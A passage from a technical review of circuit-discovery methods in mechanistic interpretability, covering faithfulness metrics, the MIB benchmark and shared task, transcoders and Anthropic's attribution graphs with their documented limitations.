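Researchers had found the reference circuits by patching, which ACDC automates and EAP estimates. If patching overlooks a redundant component, both the reference circuit and the automated method will probably leave it out, and the benchmark won't penalize the method. Some of the omissions are large. The IOI study did not intervene on the MLPs, and the Docstring circuit, when run alone, usually ranks a wrong variable name above the correct one. The reference circuits also cover very few tasks, most of them in small models, because each one takes a lot of manual work to find.

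### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Measuring faithfulness avoids the need for a key, but the score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

- the units of the graph, such as heads and MLPs or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
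- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at those the circuit does not specify
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by replacing node activations with their means at specific token positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose to well over 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges matches their hypothesis more closely. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

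The score even depends on when one averages across prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real IOI prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases too.

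The correct circuit for a tracr program can depend on the ablation method. In the program that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, which the program needs, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value on another input. This changes nothing because the positions are the same in every input, so under this method the edge is not part of the circuit.

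Conmy and colleagues had judged searches that used corrupted activations against the zero-ablation key, which helps explain ACDC's poor scores on the two tracr programs. Miller and colleagues used a key that lists only the edges that matter under resample ablation, and they adapted HISP and subnetwork probing to score edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

They conclude that a task is defined by both a set of prompts and a choice of ablation. For the IOI circuit, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model picks the right name. Percentages from studies with different ablations are not comparable, but a comparison between methods can still be fair if they are all tested with the same ablation.

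### Statistical tests of six known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits that earlier studies had used as answer keys. They began with three strict tests:

- Equivalence compares the circuit and the full model prompt by prompt. Each should outscore the other about half the time. The tolerance was 0.1, so the circuit could win on 40 to 60% of prompts.
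- Independence removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of the remaining model still vary with those of the full model. If they do, the rest of the model contains information about the task.
- Minimality looks for unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. Repeating this shows how much an irrelevant edge typically matters. A real edge should matter more than at least 90% of these.

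| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| tracr, reverse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A pass in equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure. Both tests start from the assumption that the circuit is good and reject it only if the data contradict it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a bad circuit.

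The trained circuits did much better against random circuits. Those for IOI and Greater-Than were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and those for induction and Docstring were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. This rules out luck, but the test is easy to pass because a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential edge.

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the edges of the IOI circuit without making either circuit less faithful. ACDC's best-known run had found 68 of the 262 edges in the Greater-Than circuit, but if about 130 are enough, many of the edges it missed were not needed for a faithful circuit.

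An edge that isn't needed may still be part of the mechanism. In the running example, y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), removing either component from the circuit that contains both leaves y at 1, but removing both reduces y to 0. A minimality test would mark each component as unnecessary and so penalise the circuit for including a real backup.

### Training models to contain a known circuit

A compiled tracr model has a known circuit, but most of its weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers by gradient descent to implement circuits chosen in advance. They object to using hand-found circuits as a standard because those circuits are not completely faithful, so nobody can be sure they are the ones the models use.

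The researchers start with a program whose steps are known and assign each step to particular heads or MLPs in a new transformer. They then run both on one input, replacing the result of one step with its value on another input. The loss penalises the transformer if its output differs from the program's. This technique, interchange intervention training, already existed, but it never patches components with no assigned step, so these can still influence the output.

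Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. The transformer adds the outputs of three components. The assigned one outputs 3x + 2, and the other two output x and −x. These two cancel, so patching the assigned component always gives the right answer. But if x is 1 and one patches the component that outputs x with its value for x = 4, the total becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues added a loss that penalises such changes, and another that trains the model to give the right answer without patching.

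Of the collection's 86 models, 85 implement tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of the tracr-based models, using edge-level AUC. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, whether the probing gates were on nodes or edges. Against the version with gates on nodes, the p-value was about 0.0004 and the effect size was 0.74, so a randomly chosen ACDC result beats a randomly chosen probing result about 74% of the time.

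EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG and ACDC did not differ significantly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but with only 16 models a real difference could have gone undetected. They also found very small gradients in these models, possibly because they had trained the models until every intervention gave the right output. Small gradients would hurt EAP and subnetwork probing in particular, and may be less of a problem in ordinary language models.

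The models are tiny, and each performs a single algorithm. Only the circuit's nodes affect the output under mean ablation, but the circuits are less certain under zero ablation because some other nodes also affect it.

The training also discourages redundancy. If the program uses only a, but the transformer has learned b as a backup, patching a changes the program's output to 0 but leaves the transformer's at 1. The loss penalises this mismatch, so training should remove the backup. InterpBench therefore can't show how well a method handles redundancy unless the program itself has redundant steps.

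### MIB and its two measures

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, applies the same tests to ordinary language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, chose GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Following the example of InterpBench, they also trained a model of their own to contain a known IOI circuit. There are four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
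- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt contains the answer
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenge version

The first two tasks were already standard in interpretability research, and Mueller and colleagues chose the others because they were not. They left out combinations in which the model does the task badly. That leaves 11 combinations of model and task, counting the two ARC sets separately and addition and subtraction as one task.

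Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version, so all methods use the same ablation. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the leaderboard scores it on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

The benchmark uses the same faithfulness formula as Hanna and colleagues, with the logit difference between the answers to the clean and corrupted prompts as the metric.

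Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, to find the parts that help with a task and to find every part that affects it. They defined a measure for each. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a method's circuit with a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ from 0 to 1 of f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ from 0 to 1 of |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the full model's score of 1, and 0 is best.

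Here are two invented methods, each measured at three sizes:

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of its two end values. For method A,

CPR = 0.5 · (0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 · (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65

Its distances from 1 are 1, 0.2 and 0, so

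CMD = 0.5 · (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 · (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35

Method B has a CPR of 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95. Its distances are 1, 0.4 and 0, so its CMD is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. It is better on CPR and worse on CMD because its middle circuit scores higher than the model. If a curve never rises above 1, CPR and CMD add up to 1, so they contain the same information.

MIB measures ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. The horizontal axis is linear, so small circuits hardly affect either measure. Yet Hanna and colleagues had aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, and people can only hope to understand small ones. A method whose circuits are useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% onwards would have a CMD of 0.014, close to the best scores on the benchmark. A method that fails at every size except the full model would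 have a CMD of 0.75, about the same as random circuits.

CMD also can't detect when a circuit is missing a backup component, because the circuit can still have a faithfulness of 1 without it, while using fewer edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest using CMD when the goal is to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, but CMD compares only the circuit's outputs with the model's.

### Results by method

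The AUC and CMD scores below come from Mueller and colleagues. The CPR scores come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark. The last two columns are plain averages of the published scores over the 11 combinations, for methods with results on all of them.

| Method | AUC, known IOI circuit | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen | CMD, colour questions, Qwen | Mean CMD | Mean CPR |
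|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | – |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| Attribution patching on components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
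| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

The information flow routes method makes no interventions and keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask on the edges, but needs too much memory for the larger models. It is the only baseline here that learns a mask, so the benchmark provides little evidence about Edge Pruning.

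Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG with blended inputs as the best method on average for both CPR and CMD. Its lead is clear on CPR, but on CMD it is barely ahead of EAP, which would have the slightly better average if one task-model combination, IOI on Qwen, were excluded.

Scoring edges clearly beats scoring components on CMD, partly because including a component counts all its outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. Real patching does badly on Qwen and on the model with the known circuit, although it measures exactly what EAP estimates. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes so long. They also point out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

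The choice of ablation also affects the scores. When EAP used mean activations instead of those from the corrupted prompts, its CMD for IOI on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The benchmark evaluates circuits with corrupted activations, which favours methods that also use them to find circuits.

A high CPR shows that a method can find the edges that support the right answer, but the resulting circuit may behave very differently from the model. For IOI on Gemma, EAP-IG with blended inputs has a CPR of 3.20, which means that its circuits average more than three times the full model's logit difference across all sizes. The same method has a CMD of 0.04 there. One set of circuits couldn't have both scores, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.2. The two measures must use different selections of edges, presumably by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

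### The 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues organised the competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. One entry averages the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Another uses EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning, much like Gu and colleagues' hybrid of EAP and Edge Pruning. Their best entry averages the results of all four methods.

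Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. Because an edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, they resampled the training prompts many times, recomputed the scores and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores had the largest absolute values. Finally, they replaced the greedy search for a connected circuit with integer linear programming, which treats the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem.

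| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: colour questions, Qwen | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: colour questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, all four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
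| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The combination of four methods had the best CPR on all three model-task pairs it covered. Nikankin and colleagues covered nine pairs and did well on CMD in most of them, but their CMD on colour questions with Llama was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their CMD for IOI was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen.

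Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable, and on CPR they are, but many of the CMD differences are only 0.01 or 0.02. A method's smallest circuits could be useless without changing its CMD rank. These results are as of November 2025, and the leaderboard stayed open to new entries after the competition.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can score well on MIB and still reveal little about its task. It might consist of parts the model needs for any prompt, or it might be an average of circuits that differ between prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, colour questions and the two ARC sets.

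For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG or relevance patching and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLPs as the units, and once with single neurons inside the MLPs.

Reuse is the share of an individual circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task, then repeated this with each of the other five tasks' circuits. If accuracy falls 60 points without the task's own circuit and an average of 55 points without one of the others, the specificity gap is 5 points.

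| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but the circuits for individual prompts have few neurons in common. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split activations into many rarely active directions, called features. On Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of these features behaved much like neuron circuits.

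Most of the components that the tasks share are MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLPs. Addition was the only task whose circuit was clearly specific to it. In a stricter version of the test, removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap in the same way as Hanna and colleagues. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

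Some of that overlap follows from the model's structure. In the Gemma models, more than 90% of the components in an EAP-IG circuit are MLPs. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, only 26 of them MLPs, so a 10% circuit has about 23 components and includes most of the model's MLPs. Any two such circuits must share most of their components, whatever the tasks. Setting whole MLPs to zero is also likely to damage any behaviour, although the conclusions held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation.

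The study also treats a circuit as a set of units, without considering which connections between them matter. Two tasks could use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently, in which case circuits of edges would be more specific than these results suggest. The finding therefore weakens claims about a task's heads and MLPs more than it does edge-level methods.

### Thirteen algorithms in one library

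Until recently, comparing several methods on a new task meant combining code from separate repositories with incompatible formats. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that puts thirteen algorithms behind a single interface. The user chooses an algorithm by name, and every algorithm returns scores in the same format for evaluation or editing the model.

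Ten of the thirteen algorithms are EAP or variants of it, so the choice is fairly narrow. The others are ACDC, IBCircuit and CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the algorithms on four families of models, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. Edge Pruning and subnetwork probing are not included. The shared format stores scores for components or neurons, so it doesn't preserve the edge-level detail that ACDC and EAP introduced.

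CircuitKIT also helps prepare prompts, which is often the hardest part of studying a new behaviour. It can build clean and corrupted prompts from a user's table of data, and it checks that the two have the same number of tokens and that the model answers enough questions correctly. IBCircuit and CD-T can run on clean prompts alone.

Instead of a single faithfulness score, the library offers six checks:

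- faithfulness when everything outside the circuit carries corrupted activations
- faithfulness under zero or mean ablation
- stability, meaning how similar the circuits from different samples of prompts are
- robustness to paraphrases, added distractions and other corruptions
- comparison with random circuits and with circuits chosen by the size of their weights
- performance on a related task

Seth and colleagues say they use several checks because of the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found. The six checks do not include the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed, so a circuit that leaves out a backup component could pass both faithfulness checks. The stability check might reveal the omission, but only if the algorithm keeps different components on different samples of prompts.

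## Tracing features and replacement models

The circuits in the previous sections consist of heads, MLPs and the edges between them. Such a circuit can be faithful but hard to interpret, because each of its units takes part in many unrelated computations. As a sign of this, Li and Subramani found that removing another task's heads and MLPs hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. Neurons are smaller units, but many also respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

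In 2024, researchers began building circuits from features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to have one meaning. Some also traced circuits in a more interpretable copy of the model instead of the original.

### Circuits made of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of such features and rewrites an activation x as

x = Σ over features i of [ fᵢ · vᵢ ] + b + ε

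where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is on this input, b is a constant and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Training rewards a small ε and penalises active features, so only a few of the fᵢ differ from zero on any one token.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They then treated the SAE decomposition of each activation as part of the model, with each feature and each error term as a node. The errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, and keeping them as nodes means the terms still add up to the original activation.

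Marks and colleagues reused attribution patching to score every node, then the edges, and kept those above a threshold. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to integrated gradients with ten steps. They interpolated between each node's own clean and corrupted activations instead of between input embeddings. For prompts without a corrupted partner, they measured the effect of setting a feature to zero.

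They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". They measured faithfulness in the usual way, setting everything outside the circuit to its mean, but left the earliest layers intact because features there respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes from the full model eliminated its performance.

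The comparison with neurons makes the features look better than they are, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. An error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, and the circuits broke down when the researchers removed the error nodes of the residual stream. The circuit they interpreted in detail, for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out. Marks and colleagues give a plausible account of this circuit, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others carry that information past the end of the clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb, but this account leaves about four fifths of the performance unexplained.

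Readable units were useful for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced test data, its predictions matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4%. A person then read the features in its circuit and removed those related to gender, an edit nobody could have made from a list of heads and MLPs. Accuracy rose to 88.5% for profession and fell to 54.0% for gender, close to chance.

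### Transcoders and fixed weights

SAE features describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not the computation in between. Each feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, and each neuron applies its own non-linear function, so the gradient from an earlier feature to a later one changes with the input. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would activate it on another.

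Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP instead of passing gradients through it. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output:

z = ReLU( W_enc · x + b_enc )

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

It is a wider MLP than the original, and a penalty during training keeps most of its features inactive. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

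zᵢ · ( decoder of i · encoder of j )

The first factor varies with the prompt, while the dot product in brackets depends only on the weights and so is the same for every prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. A similar formula covers contributions through an attention head, which also depend on how strongly the head attends to the earlier token.

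To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep its largest contributors, and do the same for each of those. They can also study a feature without looking at any text, by comparing its encoder with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

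The change did not make the features harder to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

### The replacement model

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers extended this approach to a whole model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

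ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of [ W_dec(k → ℓ) · a(k) ]

where a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. Models often repeat the same step in many layers to keep information strong as the residual stream grows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, and the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer.

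The replacement model has a reconstruction in place of every MLP and keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement model with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Even so, a replacement that disagrees this often is a poor substitute, and its errors grow from layer to layer.

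Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It differs from the general one in two ways:

- Attention patterns and the denominators in layer normalisation stay fixed at the values they had in the original model on that prompt.
- Each MLP output gets a constant correction equal to the transcoder's error there.

The corrections make the local model's output match the original model's exactly. They would do the same with a useless dictionary, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

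### One edge

An attribution graph describes how the local replacement model arrives at one particular next token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error corrections and the output logits. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge weight = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is its direct linear effect on the input of t. To get w, one adds up every path from the source's decoders to the target's encoder that runs through residual connections and frozen attention heads, without touching another feature.

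Suppose the source feature has an activation of 2 and writes to two layers, with effects on the target of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of activation. Its total effect per unit is 0.3, so the edge weight is 2 · 0.3 = 0.6.

The 0.3 is also the gradient of the target's input with respect to the source's activation, so the edge's weight is again activation times gradient. Attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value gives the same number with the opposite sign, (0 − 2) · 0.3 = −0.6. This would be a linear approximation in the original model, but freezing attention and normalisation and replacing the MLPs makes the direct path linear, so removing the source lowers the target's input along that path by exactly 0.6.

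However, the target feature's activation is not a linear function of its input. The activation equals the input if the input exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the incoming edges contribute 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. The input is 0.9, so the activation is also 0.9. Removing the first edge lowers the input to 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops by 0.9 rather than 0.6.

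Redundancy affects the graph differently than it affected patching. If two features each send 0.6 to a target with a threshold of 0.5, either one is enough to keep the target active, as in a logical OR, and the graph shows both edges. If the threshold is 1, the target needs both features, as in an AND, but the edges are still 0.6 each. Like EAP-IG, the graph includes both features in either case, but its edge weights don't distinguish OR from AND. The graph contains only features that are active on the prompt, so it would miss a backup feature that becomes active only after another is removed.

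### Pruning and reading the graph

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total influence of one node on another over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a logit receives 60% of its input from feature f and 40% from an error node, while f receives 75% from an input token and 25% from another error node. The influence of f on the logit is 0.6, and the token's influence is 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45. The errors account for the remaining 0.55. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens, here 0.45.

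By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers manually group features with similar roles and draw a simplified diagram of the groups.

Their graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, contains two kinds of path. One estimates the size of the sum. The other uses features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would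 have given 92.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to nine behaviours of the same model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights the finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

EAP and Edge Pruning search for circuits that serve a whole task. An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt and needs no corrupted input, so researchers can use it to study a behaviour before they have designed a task around it. However, the graph describes a replacement model rather than the original, and its explanation may not hold for other prompts, even those of the same type.

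Dunefsky and colleagues had hoped that fixed weights would provide that more general account. The weights are easy to compute, but Ameisen and colleagues found many of them meaningless, because two features can have a large weight between them and never be active on the same text. This was true of a significant share of even the largest positive weights in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Restricting the analysis to features that activate on addition problems removed most of the noise.

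### Checking a graph by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs' predictions about the original model by removing features from that model one at a time, on 20 prompts, and measuring how much later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the removed feature's influence on those later features in the graph.

This result is less impressive than it seems because, as the paper notes, the experiments kept attention frozen. A direct edge then represents a fixed linear effect, and the intervention applies that same effect, so the edge is almost bound to pass. The real test is whether changes further along a chain of features also match the graph.

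Another experiment tested this more directly by applying the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement fell with each further layer, and the responses diverged far more in size than in direction. Larger dictionaries made the mismatch slightly worse, although they reconstruct activations better.

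The case studies are more encouraging, but their tests were loose. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often to a negative multiple of their normal value, and chose the layers where the effect was largest. They deliberately did not test whether the simplified diagrams that people read suffice to produce the behaviour, because these diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. Earlier circuits had to pass this test of faithfulness.

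### Where the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues describe their method's failures at unusual length. The most serious is that the method freezes attention, so its graphs do not explain why the model attends to a particular token. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it, which is the central part of the mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because it attends to the option labelled B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer.

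Circuits of attention heads can explain why a head attends to a particular token, which attribution graphs leave out. An attribution graph would be poorly suited to the indirect object identification (IOI) task, because most of the manual circuit explains why the name mover heads attend to "Mary".

In principle, researchers could trace attention in the same way. The score between two positions is a product of a query and a key, and both are sums of features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of features. With about 100 active features at each position, a single score in one head has 10,000 terms. The computation may also be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. Ameisen and colleagues suggest learning sparse replacements for attention layers too, and call this one of the most important directions for future work.

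They report other failures as well:

- When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on those words were errors, so the graph could not show why the model refused.
- A feature can matter because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which known names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so matched prompts are still useful.
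- Features can be too narrow. On twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", no single feature was active every time.

### Do replacement models use the same mechanism?

Merging seven Copenhagen features into one layer makes a graph shorter but also removes steps that the original model may take. Suppose a model computes A in its first layer and turns A into B in its second. Per-layer transcoders need two active features to describe this, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that writes A to the first layer's output and B to the second's. This reconstructs both outputs perfectly but omits the step from A to B.

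Training encourages this shortcut. The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* levels off at a maximum of λ for each strongly active feature, so the total penalty is almost 2λ for two strong features and almost λ for one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the effect in a toy model that computes Boolean functions with a known circuit. The transcoder represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same output. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. An earlier post on the same work, written after a one-week project, reports that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give very different explanations of the same behaviour.

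Per-layer transcoders have problems of their own. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 of them on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the later layers, about half or more of all feature activations came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP. They also compared each transcoder's matrix of derivatives with the MLP's to test whether the two respond similarly to small changes in input. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the matrices was about 0.3. The neuron copies alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only 0.05.

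Those other features also depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of these were neuron copies.

So researchers may not need a learned dictionary for every circuit. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction on the output. This replacement model had a lower KL divergence from the original than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also cite *Language Model Circuits Are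 Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which found that neurons can sometimes give circuits as small and faithful as those made of features, in contrast to the 1,500 neurons in the agreement experiment.

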